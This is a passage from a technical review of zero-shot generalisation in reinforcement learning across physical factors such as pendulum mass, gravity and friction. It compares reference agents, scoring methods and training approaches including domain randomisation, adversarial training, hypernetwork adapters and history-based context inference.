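| Agent | Information about the context | Overlapping | Non-overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | None, and no memory | 0.71 [0.67, 0.73] | 0.41 [0.39, 0.44] |
| Amago | None, but has memory | 0.73 [0.70, 0.75] | 0.73 [0.72, 0.75] |
| Concat | True values as extra inputs | 0.71 [0.68, 0.74] | 0.74 [0.72, 0.76] |
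| Decision Adapter | True values, through hypernetworks | 0.75 [0.74, 0.76] | 0.77 [0.75, 0.78] |
| DMA\*-SH | Inferred from recent transitions | 0.76 [0.75, 0.76] | 0.80 [0.79, 0.81] |

In the overlapping environments, an agent with neither memory nor context information scores as well as Concat, which receives the factors' true values, so good returns there are weak evidence that an agent uses the factors. In the non-overlapping environments, such an agent falls far behind. Part of this difference is due to the labelling, because Benad and colleagues decided which environments were non-overlapping partly by how well such agents performed.

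They report that DMA\*-SH outperformed domain randomisation by 58.1 per cent on average in held-out contexts. But in the combined scores above, the advantage is about 7 per cent in overlapping environments and 95 per cent in non-overlapping ones.

Another of their measurements shows that an agent may need little information about a factor that varies. In a task with a movable point mass and an invertible motor, they tracked how much information the encoder's eight numbers contained about motor direction and about mass. Returns in eval-out reached their maximum when the information about direction levelled off. Information about mass continued to change afterwards, but returns did not improve. An experimenter who saw only high returns at unseen masses might conclude that the agent had learned how mass acts, when information about motor direction was nearly enough to achieve them. In a task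 with a two-jointed arm, returns kept rising along with the information about arm length.

A score of 0.76 means that an agent got 76 per cent of the way between two fixed bounds, such as 0 and 1,000. Because the bounds are the same in every context of an environment, that score could be close to the best possible under strong gravity but well below it under weak gravity. An experimenter needs to compare the agent with others to tell how close its score is to the best possible.

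### Five reference agents

| Reference agent | Training | What a comparison can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | The environment gives most of the return to any policy |
| Nominal policy | Default factor values only | The default behaviour still works at the new value |
| Generalist without memory | All training contexts, with no information about the factors | One compromise policy explains the score |
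| Agent given the true values | All training contexts, with the factor values as input | A shortfall comes from poor control, when the agent failed to identify the factor |
| Specialist | The test context itself | No policy could have done better |

The random agent matters most when the reward includes a bonus for each step or a penalty for effort, because an agent can then collect a respectable return without making progress. Comparing the nominal policy with the specialist directly shows whether a test requires new behaviour. If the two perform equally well at a held-out value, success at that value is no evidence that an agent has learned about the factor.

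An agent that beats the nominal policy but only equals the generalist may just have benefited from a wider range of training contexts. The generalist should have no memory, because with memory it could infer the factor. In the benchmark above, such inference could explain much of the difference between Amago and domain randomisation in the non-overlapping environments, though Amago also uses a different learning algorithm and a much larger network. Beating the generalist shows that the agent uses some information about the context, but the agent could still be using it only to recall the nearest training environment.

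The agent given the true values helps to explain why the tested agent fails. If it succeeds where the tested agent fails, the tested agent probably could not identify the context. If both fail and the specialist succeeds, the difficulty is in extending the control policy to the new value. However, the score of an agent given the true values is not an upper limit, because DMA\*-SH scored higher than both such agents in the non-overlapping environments even though it had to infer the context.

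*Causal Curiosity* uses both a specialist and a generalist as references. The specialist's return is a good estimate of the best achievable return only if the specialist trains well. On a heavy pendulum with a reward only at the top, an agent that starts from scratch may never discover the swing-up, while a generalist that learned on lighter pendulums already has most of the skill. The specialist's return would then be too low, and the generalist would appear to exceed the best achievable return. Training should continue until the specialist's return stops rising, and a second specialist that starts from the generalist's weights is also worth training. If any other agent does better in the test context, its return is the better estimate, allowing for uncertainty in the averages.

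Numerical computation can replace the specialist for a system as small as a pendulum. Girard divided the pendulum's angles and speeds into a grid of 501 by 501 points, allowed 101 torque levels, and calculated the best torque at every point. The result is optimal apart from errors from the grid, and it doesn't depend on whether a training run goes well.

A reference can also be strong in some contexts and weak in others. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) compares its method with ordinary training and with "local domain randomisation", which trains in real simulations of contexts close to the original one and is used as an idealised benchmark. In a running task where the context was the target speed, local domain randomisation did better than ordinary training in most contexts, but ordinary training gave the best results above a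 target speed of 2.6. Target speed changes the reward, not the physics, but the same thing could happen with mass or gravity. Access to nearby contexts is an advantage near the original context, but it may not help far away.

### What the generalisation gap leaves out

The generalisation gap, introduced earlier, compares an agent with itself instead of with a reference agent:

GenGap(π) = E[ J_c(π) over training contexts ] − E[ J_c(π) over test contexts ]

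The gap can shrink because an agent gets worse in training without getting better in the test. A policy that does badly everywhere can also have a small gap.

The shared-hypernetwork study shows how comparing only drops in score can mislead. In the non-overlapping environments, domain randomisation scored 0.44 in the training contexts and 0.41 over all three sets, a drop of 0.03. DMA\*-SH went from 0.84 to 0.80, a drop of 0.04. The smaller drop makes domain randomisation look slightly better at generalising, but it had already failed in training, so its score had little room to fall.

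Specialists help to interpret the gap between an agent's training and test scores. Suppose they average 500 in the training contexts and 450 in the test contexts, while the tested agent earns 480 and 400. Of the agent's 80-point gap, 50 points reflect harder test contexts, since the specialists lose that much too. The other 30 arise because the agent falls 20 points short of the specialists in training and 50 short in the test. Kirk and colleagues recommend using the gap alongside test performance, not instead of it, and see a use for it when absolute scores on different benchmarks are not comparable.

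### Two scales for the same return

A normalised score shows where a return lies between a lower and an upper reference:

score = (agent's return − lower reference) / (specialist's return − lower reference)

The choice of lower reference can change the conclusion. Suppose that in the test contexts a random policy earns 50 on average, the nominal policy 380, the tested agent 400 and the specialist 450. The agent scores 350/400, or 88 per cent, with the random policy as the lower reference, but 20/70, or 29 per cent, with the nominal policy.

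Both figures are correct. The agent performs the task well, but the nominal policy, which had no training on other factor values, would score 83 per cent on the first scale. An evaluation should report both scores and the four returns behind them. A reader who saw only the 88 per cent would think the agent had generalised successfully, and one who saw only the 29 per cent would think it could barely do the task.

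The second score is also more sensitive to errors in the references. If a poorly trained specialist reached only 410, the second score would rise from 29 to 67 per cent, but the first only from 88 to 97. When the nominal policy scores the same as the specialist, the second score is undefined because its denominator is zero. The experimenter should then report that the context did not require new behaviour.

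Averages create a further problem. The invented returns below use four pendulum masses and two agents with the same average.

| Mass (kg) | Random | Nominal | Agent A | Agent B | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 480 | 480 | 460 | 480 |
| 1.1 | 50 | 470 | 470 | 440 | 470 |
| 1.4 | 50 | 440 | 440 | 400 | 450 |
| 1.8 | 50 | 130 | 210 | 300 | 400 |
| Average | 50 | 380 | 400 | 400 | 450 |

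Both agents have the same two scores on the averaged returns, 88 and 29 per cent. But at 1.8 kg, where the nominal policy fails, agent A covers 30 per cent of the distance from the nominal policy to the specialist and agent B covers 63 per cent. Agent B has adapted much better to the heavy pendulum but loses some return on the lighter ones, while agent A behaves like the nominal policy at three of the four masses. This difference cannot be seen in either averaged score. Averaging the second score over contexts would not help either, because it is undefined at 0.8 and 1.1 kg.

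Results for each context are therefore as important as the average. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) trained agents on pendulums of five lengths, from 0.07 to 1.58, tested them on ten, from 0.01 to 10, and plotted the scores at every test length. Gravitational torque is proportional to length, so holding the longest pendulum horizontal takes 1,000 times as much torque as holding the shortest. If the motor stays the same, one average could mix trivial contexts with hopeless ones.

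An experimenter can look for both kinds before testing a new method by running the nominal policy and a specialist at each candidate value. The main claim should be based on values where the two differ clearly. A few values where they agree are worth keeping in a separate group, to detect an agent that improves on heavy pendulums by getting worse on ordinary ones. The experimenter should then retrain the reference agents with new seeds for the final comparison. If a value was chosen because the nominal policy did badly there, that poor result may be partly due to chance.

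## Training agents without information about the factors

An agent can succeed at an unfamiliar mass without any information about mass, as the fixed balancing rule showed. Several training methods aim to produce a single policy that works across a range of factor values while receiving only the current state. Their results show how well an agent can perform just by tolerating changes in the factors, which gives a baseline for agents that use information about them.

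For a pendulum, the current state is the angle and the speed. A 1 kg and a 2 kg pendulum can pass through the same angle at the same speed, and the policy then treats them identically. The policy can still react to the effects of mass. The heavier pendulum gains less speed from the same push, so it soon reaches a different state, for which the policy may output a different command. This feedback requires no estimate of the mass. Without a record of its earlier commands, the policy cannot distinguish a pendulum that is slow because it is heavy from one that is slow because the push has only just begun.

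The state contains evidence of some factors. For example, a heavily loaded robot may stand with its knees more bent, and a policy trained under many loads could learn to push harder in that posture. Training under a single load does not encourage this response.

### Four ways to train one policy

The simplest method is to train only at the factors' default values, which produces the nominal policy. If two policies do equally well at those values, training does not favour the one that would also cope with a heavier body, so whether the nominal policy tolerates a change depends largely on chance.

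In domain randomisation, the experimenter chooses a range for each factor and draws new values at the start of every episode. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise its average return over the draws. If the policy receives only the state, the best it can do is follow the rule with the highest average return, even if that rule is not the best for any single draw.

This compromise can make a policy cautious. Suppose a runner must choose one speed v and falls if v exceeds a limit L, which depends on the friction of the ground. The return is v if it stays upright and 0 if it falls. If the experimenter draws L evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the chance of staying upright is 1.5 − v. The average return is then v(1.5 − v), which is highest at v = 0.75, below the default limit of 1.

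| Training | Speed | Return at default friction | Average return, L from 0.5 to 1.5 | Contexts with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Randomised, L from 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 40% |
| Randomised, L from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 25% |
| Worst case, L from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |

Training on a wider range of friction makes the runner slower, which reduces its return on ordinary ground by a quarter. A runner that knew the fastest safe speed could run at exactly that speed and would average 1.00. The most cautious runner never falls, and it would also stay upright on any surface with more grip than those in training. A test that counted only falls would therefore show perfect generalisation over friction, even though the runner has only learned to go slowly.

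*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) replaced random variation with a second learning agent, the adversary, which applies forces to the first agent's body. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, so it learns to push where a push most reduces the agent's reward. The agent trains for a number of updates while the adversary's policy stays fixed, and then the two swap roles.

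The method treats unfamiliar physics as an extra force. On the default pendulum without damping, the motor produces 5 N m at full command. An opposing torque of 2.5 N m then makes the pendulum accelerate as if its mass had doubled from 1 kg to 2 kg. More generally, opposing the motor with a fraction 1 − 1/m of its own torque imitates a mass of m kilograms, so an adversary limited to 2.5 N m can imitate any mass from 1 to 2 kg. To imitate a lighter pendulum, the adversary would have to assist the motor, which it will learn to do only if the extra push makes the agent perform worse.

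An adversary with the full 5 N m could cancel all of the motor's torque, so the pendulum would never leave the bottom and the agent would learn nothing. Pinto and colleagues warn that very strong forces make learning unstable and can prevent the agent from ever completing the task. The experimenter therefore has to choose a limit on the adversary's force, which plays the same role as the width of the range in domain randomisation.

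The remaining method changes a factor during an episode, for example by lengthening and shortening a pole while the agent balances it. A policy that receives only the state still cannot identify the pole's current length, but it has to learn feedback that keeps working as the length changes.

### Early tests, from 2017 to 2021

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with an adversary and compared them with ordinary policies. The simulated bodies included HalfCheetah, the one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, and all training used the standard mass and friction. When tested with the physics unchanged, the best adversarially trained policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah, against 5,093 for the best ordinary one. On the walker, it scored 5,854 against 5,418. The best policies of each kind scored almost the same on the hopper and a swimming robot.

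They then changed the torso mass, the friction, or both. The ordinary policies' returns fell considerably as friction moved away from its training value, while the adversarially trained policies' returns fell less. On the hopper and HalfCheetah, adversarial training also gave higher returns for most combinations of mass and friction. They left out the swimmer because changing its mass or friction made little difference to its policy.

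Mass and friction stayed constant while these agents trained, so the agents saw no examples of how changing either one affects motion. The policies also received only the current positions and velocities. Their success at a new mass therefore shows that training against pushes can make a policy tolerate changes that never occurred in training. Part of the advantage on HalfCheetah and the walker may come from better control, since the adversarially trained policies already performed better at the default settings.

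*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tested whether methods designed for generalisation beat plain ones on the same test. It used six simulated tasks, each with two or three varied factors and three versions. The first version kept every factor at its default, the "random" version drew each factor from a range around the default, and the "extreme" version drew each from the bands on either side of that range. For the pendulum, the length and mass multipliers ran from 0.75 to 1.25 in the random version, and from 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the extreme version.

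Packer and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, both on their own and combined with each of two specialised schemes, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt updates the policy using only the episodes with the lowest returns, in this case the worst tenth. RL² gives the policy a memory so that it can infer the factors, as the next section explains. They measured the percentage of episodes in which an agent reached a fixed goal, such as walking 20 metres, and repeated the whole procedure five times, including the search for good settings.

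| Method | Default | "Interpolation" | "Extrapolation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 ± 6 | 77 ± 1 | 64 ± 2 |
| PPO | 78 ± 2 | 71 ± 7 | 48 ± 3 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 ± 3 | 8 ± 1 | 2 ± 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 ± 8 | 85 ± 7 | 59 ± 6 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 ± 7 | 46 ± 5 | 34 ± 5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 ± 4 | 30 ± 9 | 21 ± 4 |

These are averages over the six tasks, with feed-forward networks (which have no memory) for all but RL². The plain methods did better than most of the specialised ones, and plain A2C had the highest extrapolation score. EPOpt improved on PPO by 15 points in interpolation and 11 in extrapolation, but much of that came from the pendulum task, where plain PPO never learned to succeed even at the default. Over the other five tasks, EPOpt's advantage in extrapolation was only about 2 points. Its clearest benefit was on the hopper, where it raised PPO's interpolation score from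 40 to 81 per cent.

The "interpolation" score comes from training and testing on the random version, so with 15,000 training episodes the test values lie very close to training values. The "extrapolation" score is the geometric mean of three success rates: one from agents trained on the random version and tested on the extreme one, and two from agents trained only at the default and tested on the random and extreme versions. Two of the three rates therefore measure how well a policy trained only at the default tolerates change. In the extreme version, every varied factor leaves its range at once, so the score cannot be used to tell how an agent copes with one factor alone.

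Packer and colleagues chose the ranges so that a policy trained at the default would struggle on the random version and fail on the extreme one, but this did not always work. On the pendulum, A2C's extrapolation score was 90 per cent. This score is the geometric mean of three success rates, so each rate must be at least 0.90³, or about 0.73. Policies trained only at the default therefore succeeded in at least about 73 per cent of the extreme episodes. In a task where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, plain PPO scored 84 per cent in interpolation and 90 per cent in extrapolation, apparently because the extreme version included many light cars with strong engines.

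In videos of one run of the experiment, HalfCheetah agents trained on varied physics leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer strides than those trained on the default physics. Packer and colleagues suggest that this gait made them slower but less likely to fall in difficult contexts.

However, domain randomisation does not guarantee an improvement. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) trained a two-legged walker with PPO under either default or randomised physics, using 12 training seeds for each. They then tested the policies under changes in mass, friction, gravity and wind (a constant horizontal force).

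| Size of the changes at test | Trained at the default | Trained with randomised physics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,725 ± 344 | 3,418 ± 549 |
| 0.2 | 3,229 ± 409 | 2,985 ± 486 |
| 0.4 | 2,462 ± 394 | 2,468 ± 342 |

The size of the changes is the spread of the distribution they were drawn from, and randomised training used a spread of 0.2. Randomisation lowered the walker's score by about 300 points at the default setting and did not improve it at the largest changes. Randomisation helped more often than not across the study's five tasks, so the walker is an exception. Adding adversarial noise to the agent's observations helped in some tasks and hurt in others.

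Zhao and colleagues also compared seven variants of PPO and found that those with higher training returns tended to do worse under changed physics. In four of the five tasks, the correlation was between −0.42 and −0.63. With seven points, a correlation must be at least about 0.75 in size to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so none of these results is conclusive alone. Smaller networks often generalised better than the standard size, which would be consistent with the standard ones learning behaviour too specific to the training physics.

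*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2021) lets experimenters change one property at a time. It simulates a three-fingered robot that moves blocks into a goal shape. The experimenter can set block mass, block size, floor friction, gravity and many other variables. Each variable has two non-overlapping sets of values, A for training and B for testing. To test generalisation over block mass alone, the experimenter draws the mass from B and every other variable from A.

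Each agent trained under one of three curricula. One kept the whole environment fixed, another changed only the goal, and the third redrew every variable from A in each episode. Combining the three curricula with four tasks, three learning algorithms and five seeds gave 180 agents. Ahmed and colleagues defined 12 evaluation protocols, each of which changes certain variables and holds the rest at their defaults. Some change only the block's mass, from either A or B. Others change the positions of the block and the goal, then also mass, then also friction, and the last two change everything. The score is the share of the goal shape that the blocks fill at the end of an episode, averaged over 200 episodes.

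On the task of pushing a block to a goal, the agents' performance closely reflected what they had experienced in training. Agents trained in the fixed environment coped with new starting positions but not with new goals, while agents trained with changing goals handled new goals well. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the fixed-environment agents' success with new starting positions to exploration, because these agents had pushed the block to many places during training. Pushing the block could not have exposed them to a different mass.

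Agents trained with everything randomised learned almost nothing, even after 100 million steps. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the agents may have needed more training, or that there may be no single strategy that works for all the hidden values. Training an agent that receives the true values would help decide between these explanations. The result does not show that randomising the physics alone would fail, because this curriculum also varied everything else, including the goals.

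The labels A and B describe sets of values, regardless of which values a particular agent encountered in training. An agent trained in the fixed environment encountered only one block mass, so any other mass was new to it, whether it came from A or B.

### Choosing a reward by its results in other contexts

The same difficulty with labels affects a more recent method. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained policies only at the default physics but used returns from other contexts to choose the training reward. They did this because the owner of a private system may be willing to report how well a policy performed but not to share recordings of what happened.

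The method adds a weighted sum of the state and command values to the ordinary reward. A negative weight on forward speed, for example, would discourage an agent from running at the limit of its grip. After 30 million steps of ordinary training, an evolutionary search proposes 60 sets of weights, and a copy of the policy trains with each set for 81,920 steps at the default physics. Each copy then runs in 25 validation contexts, with two factors at 0.1 to 3.0 times their defaults, and the search receives only the copy's ordinary return. The search shifts towards the weights that gave the best returns, and the best copy becomes the starting policy for the next round, for up to 100 rounds.

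Usaratniwart and colleagues tested the final policies in 100 new contexts from the same range, 0.1 to 3.0. They compared these with the nominal policy and with a policy trained with domain randomisation directly in the 25 validation contexts and the default one. The factors were mass and gravity for a pendulum balanced on a cart, and torso mass and floor friction for the other bodies. The returns are means and standard deviations over five trials.

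| Task | Default only | Domain randomisation | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

Reward shaping had a higher average than the nominal policy in every task, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, which lowered the threshold to 0.00625. The design could not have produced a significant result, because with five trials per method the lowest p-value this test can give is 0.0079, even when every trial of one method beats every trial of the other. The pendulum and hopper results reached that minimum.

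A second experiment scaled the two factors separately from 0.1 to 4.5 times their defaults, on a 15-by-15 grid. Usaratniwart and colleagues call the region up to 3.0 "in-distribution" and everything beyond it "out-of-distribution". In most tasks, returns stayed high when only one factor went above 3.0 but fell sharply when both did.

The label is accurate for the agent trained with domain randomisation but misleading for the other two. Both of those policies trained at a single value of each factor, so every grid context except the default was new to them. The range up to 3.0 covers the contexts that guided the choice of reward and policy. The test interpolates between these validation contexts within that range and extrapolates from them beyond it.

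The result therefore shows that selection can find a policy that tolerates a wide range of masses and frictions, even though the policy trains on only one value of each. It does not show that the agent learned how mass or friction acts, since its training data included no variation in either and the policy receives only the current state as input. It also does not show that such a policy would handle a change its designers had not anticipated, because the search scored up to 6,000 candidates, each in all 25 validation contexts, on changes in the same two factors.

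It is also unclear how much the altered reward contributed. Training runs differ by chance, and keeping the best of 60 copies in every round favours those that happen to tolerate other physics. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two effects would require running the same selection with an unchanged reward. The method needs less information about the other contexts than domain randomisation does, but a full search uses about 490 million training steps after the initial 30 million, compared with 50 million for domain randomisation.

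The sharp fall in performance with two factors out of range has more than one possible cause. For the pendulum on a cart, weight is proportional to mass times gravity. At the far corner of the grid, it is about 20 times the default, compared with 9 times at the corner of the validation range and at most 13.5 times with only one factor above 3.0. The far corner is therefore a much larger change as well as a new combination. No specialists were trained there, so the results don't show whether any policy could have done better.

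### Changing a factor during the episode

*Dynamic Context Scheduling* tests whether changing a factor within each training episode helps an agent in test episodes where the factor stays constant. One schedule varies the factor as a sine wave, c_t = c₀ + A sin(ωt), where c₀ is the factor's value at the start of the episode, A is the wave's amplitude and ω is its frequency. Other schedules make the factor drift steadily, wander at random or jump.

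The study varied the length of a pole balanced on a cart, the position of a load on a two-legged walker and the position of a load in a racing car. The table gives the results for policies that did not receive the factor's value. Each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, with the first and third quartiles in brackets.

| Task | Training seeds | Factor fixed in each training episode | Best schedule |
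|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 10 | 410 [383, 437] | 463 [431, 494] |
| Two-legged walker | 8 | 92 [61, 113] | 131 [95, 168] |
| Racing car | 5 | 104 [−59, 379] | 592 [549, 626] |

These scores combine contexts inside and outside the training range. For the pole, separate results show that the schedules helped mainly at lengths above the range, with only small gains below and inside it. Above the range, agents trained with fixed lengths did best early in training and got worse around the midpoint, as if they were becoming too specialised. The schedules largely prevented this decline. Averaging over all 16 test lengths hides this difference, as would comparing each agent's best performance during training instead of its final performance. The same pattern was much weaker for the walker and the car.

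The improvement on the racing car is too large to dismiss, but better generalisation may not be the main cause. Fixed training gave very uneven results on this task, with a first quartile below zero, so some runs had failed to learn it properly. A schedule that made training more reliable would raise the score in both familiar and unfamiliar contexts. The smaller gains may be overstated because the table shows the best of many schedules, apparently chosen by the same score that it reports.

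Such choices can be unreliable. In a search for schedules with several stages, experimenters tried 240 combinations on the pole task with four seeds each, using agents that did receive the pole length. When they retrained the 20 best with ten seeds, the ranking changed substantially and some performed worse than fixed training.

*Dynamic Context Scheduling* concludes that scheduled agents do better because of the order in which they experience states and factor values, not because they visit more varied states. On the pole task, it divided the possible states into 20,736 cells and counted those that each agent visited. All the training methods covered between 6.5 and 6.8 per cent of the cells, with no significant difference.

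Any benefit from changing a factor within an episode may come simply from exposing the agent to more values. The agents with fixed episodes drew from a small set of values, such as three positions of the walker's load, while a schedule also passes through the values in between. Training an agent with a new value drawn from the whole range for each episode, then kept fixed, would show whether the changes within an episode matter or whether more values are enough. In the earlier walker experiments, Zhao and colleagues redrew the physics at every time step during training. Under the same kind of variation, the resulting policies had an average return of 3,225, against 3,134 for policies trained at the default, a difference well within the spread between runs.

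## Training agents that are told the factors or infer them

An agent can adjust its commands to a pendulum's mass if it has information beyond the current state. The experimenter may provide the mass, or the agent may infer from the pendulum's recent motion how strongly the motor moves the pendulum. With either kind of information, the agent can learn how a factor affects the motion, but it may still use the information only to choose the behaviour it learned in the most similar training environment.

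### Adding the values to the input

The simplest mechanism appends the factor values to the state, so that a pendulum policy receives angle, speed, mass, gravity and length. The first layer of its network then computes

h = σ(W s + V c + r)

Here s is the state, c is the context, W and V are matrices of learned weights, r is a learned offset, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Because c stays fixed during an episode, V c only shifts each unit's input by a constant amount. The later layers have to turn that shift into different behaviour.

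To act correctly, a policy often has to multiply a number from the context by a number from the state. For example, if a heavier pendulum is to respond as quickly as a lighter one to the same small deviation from upright, its command must be larger in proportion to its mass. A network of this kind can approximate the product over its training range but may be wrong outside it.

A motor that may be wired backwards gives a small example. Let c be 1 for the normal motor and −1 for the reversed one, let the state s be a single number, and suppose the right command is c × s. The formula |s + c| − 1 equals c × s whenever s is between −1 and 1, and two ordinary network units can compute it. But when s is 2 and the motor is reversed, the formula gives 0 instead of −2. A network that learned this formula from states between −1 and 1 would make no mistakes in training but would fail to move the reversed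 motor when s is 2.

Early experiments on whether the extra inputs help were hard to compare. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *CARL* that several papers had tested generalisation on a pole balanced on a cart, each with its own set of pole lengths. Their benchmark library adds explicit contexts to existing environments, including the pendulum, simulated walking robots and Super Mario levels. Of its 131 factors, 98 per cent affect the transitions and 5 per cent the reward. Experimenters choose the range of each factor and whether the agent sees its value, so they can train the same agent with and without that information. Benjamins and colleagues reported that agents given the context learned faster and generalised better than agents that had to infer it.

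In a follow-up, *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) found that simple environments become hard for standard agents once the context varies, and argued that optimal behaviour across contexts requires information about the context. This argument does not show how much return an agent loses without that information, and the loss may be small. In the overlapping environments of the shared-hypernetwork study, for example, agents scored the same with and without the true context values.

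### Letting the factors change the network's weights

An adapter lets the context change how the policy responds to the state. A hypernetwork takes the context as input and outputs the weights of a small module inside the policy:

h_out = σ(A(c) h_in)

Only the matrix A(c) changes between contexts, and the policy's other weights stay the same. The learning algorithm computes how each generated weight affected the result and adjusts the hypernetwork accordingly. If the hypernetwork learns to output a weight proportional to the mass, the balancing command grows in proportion to the mass at every angle. For the reversed motor, the hypernetwork only has to change the sign of one weight.

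Beukman and colleagues introduced an adapter of this kind, the Decision Adapter, in 2023. It scored slightly higher than appended inputs in the shared-hypernetwork study. An adapter makes the required multiplication easier to represent but does not solve extrapolation. If the training masses stop at 1.5 kg, training does not determine the weights the hypernetwork outputs for 3 kg.

### Calculating samples for nearby contexts

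Both mechanisms need training contexts that differ. If every training episode uses a 1 kg pendulum, the mass input is always 1, and the network can't learn from training how to respond to other values. Context sample enhancement (CSE), the method in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, supplies this variation by calculation, which requires equations for the derivatives of the next state and the reward with respect to each factor.

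The agent collects ordinary experience in one context, c₀. Each stored sample contains a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The method chooses a small change Δc and estimates what would have happened in the context c₀ + Δc:

new s′ = s′ + (∂s′/∂c) Δc

new r = r + (∂r/∂c) Δc + (∂r/∂s′)(∂s′/∂c) Δc

The last term accounts for any change in the reward caused by the change in the next state. The method then relabels the sample with the context c₀ + Δc, and the agent trains on it as if it had come from a real simulation.

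The pendulum shows how far such estimates can be trusted. At full command, the motor produces an acceleration of 5/m rad/s², where m is the mass in kilograms, so the derivative with respect to mass at 1 kg is −5 rad/s² per kilogram.

| Mass (kg) | Estimated acceleration | True acceleration | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.5 | 4.55 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

For small changes in mass, the error grows with the square of the change. At 2 kg, an agent trained on the estimated samples would learn that the motor has no effect. For gravity, the estimate is almost exact over one short time step because acceleration depends linearly on gravity.

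The paper proves a similar square law for the agent's predictions of future return. In a small grid world, where the experimenters could calculate the exact values, the error followed this law closely. For deterministic physics, the proof requires

γ < 1 / [(D + D₂‖Δc‖)(1 + L)]

The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. D bounds how strongly the next state depends on the current state, action and context, and D₂ bounds how quickly that dependence changes. L measures how sharply the policy's command changes with its inputs. In the pendulum experiment, γ was 0.99, and D was at least 1 because a small difference in angle persists to the next time step. For the guarantee to hold, L would have to be below about 0.01, and such a policy would hardly react to the pendulum. The guarantee therefore does not cover a useful pendulum policy, so the case for the method depends on its test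 results.

The experimenters compared CSE with two reference methods, plain training and local domain randomisation. They trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy on 64 episodes per context. In both tasks, the context included a goal, which was a torque to hold for the pendulum and a position for the cart.

| What changed at test | Pendulum | Pole on a cart |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | CSE and local randomisation beat plain training | Plain training did best |
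| Mass | Similar up to about 1.6, then plain training did best | Similar, with CSE slightly ahead at pole masses above 1.75 |
| Length | Similar | Local randomisation did best, and CSE slightly beat plain training in most contexts |
| Goal | CSE and local randomisation beat plain training | CSE did best for distant goals |

Among the physical factors, CSE's clear success was with the pendulum's gravity. It did poorly with the cart's gravity, probably partly because the changes Δc were too small relative to that factor. They had a total size of 0.1 across all the factors, and the cart's default gravity was 10, so CSE altered it by at most 1 per cent in training. The same change could double the pole's default mass of 0.1 or reduce it to zero. Scaling the changes to each factor's default value would give a fairer test.

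The plainly trained policy also received the context as input, even though the context values never changed during its training. Its response to a new gravity value at test time therefore depended on weights that training had left largely undetermined. A policy trained the same way but without the context input would be a better reference, because only the changed physics could make it fail.

In CSE, gravity was constant in the simulator but varied in the training samples, and the information about how it acts came from the designer's equations. When CSE succeeds, the agent may well have learned how gravity acts, but this success is not evidence that an agent can cope with a factor its training contained no information about.

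### Inferring a code from recent motion

A deployed robot often has no sensor for its payload or the floor's friction. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) (Kumar and colleagues, 2021) uses the true values during training and replaces them with an estimate at test time. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) describes RMA's two phases.

1. The simulator supplies the true context c. An encoder ψ compresses it into a short code z = ψ(c), and the policy chooses actions from the current observation and z. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and policy together, so the encoder tends to keep the differences between contexts that help the policy. The experimenter then selects the best saved version.
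2. The encoder and policy stay fixed. A second network φ, the history adapter, reads the last H observations and actions, written h, and outputs an estimate ẑ = φ(h). The policy acts on ẑ instead of z, while ordinary supervised learning adjusts φ to reduce the average of (ψ(c) − φ(h))².

At test time, the agent needs only φ and the policy. Letting the policy act on ẑ in the second phase is important because a wrong estimate leads to unusual movements, and φ must learn to make estimates from those too.

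The second phase can work only if the recent motion contains enough information to determine the code. Without damping, the default pendulum moves identically to one with twice the mass and twice the motor gain. An encoder that outputs the mass divided by the gain gives both pendulums the code 0.2, which φ can learn to estimate. But the first phase might equally well produce an encoder that gives them the codes 1 and 2, with a policy that responds correctly to each. The two pendulums then produce the same histories with different target codes. If they are equally common, the estimate that minimises the squared error is 1.5, and the policy may not respond sensibly to that code.

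Grooten and colleagues' method, SPARC, merges the two phases. It trains an expert policy, which receives the true context, alongside an adapter policy, which receives the history. The adapter policy regularly copies the expert's weights for everything except the history adapter. The code that the history adapter must match keeps changing as the expert improves, but the experimenter doesn't have to choose when to end the first phase, and training can continue indefinitely. By default, the adapter policy controls the agent throughout training, so the training data includes its mistakes from early on.

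### Racing about 100 unseen cars

Grooten and colleagues tested SPARC in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual they were in features such as mass, length, weight distribution and type of drive, and held out the most unusual fifth. The table shows the percentage of held-out cars with which each agent completed a lap, with standard errors over three training seeds.

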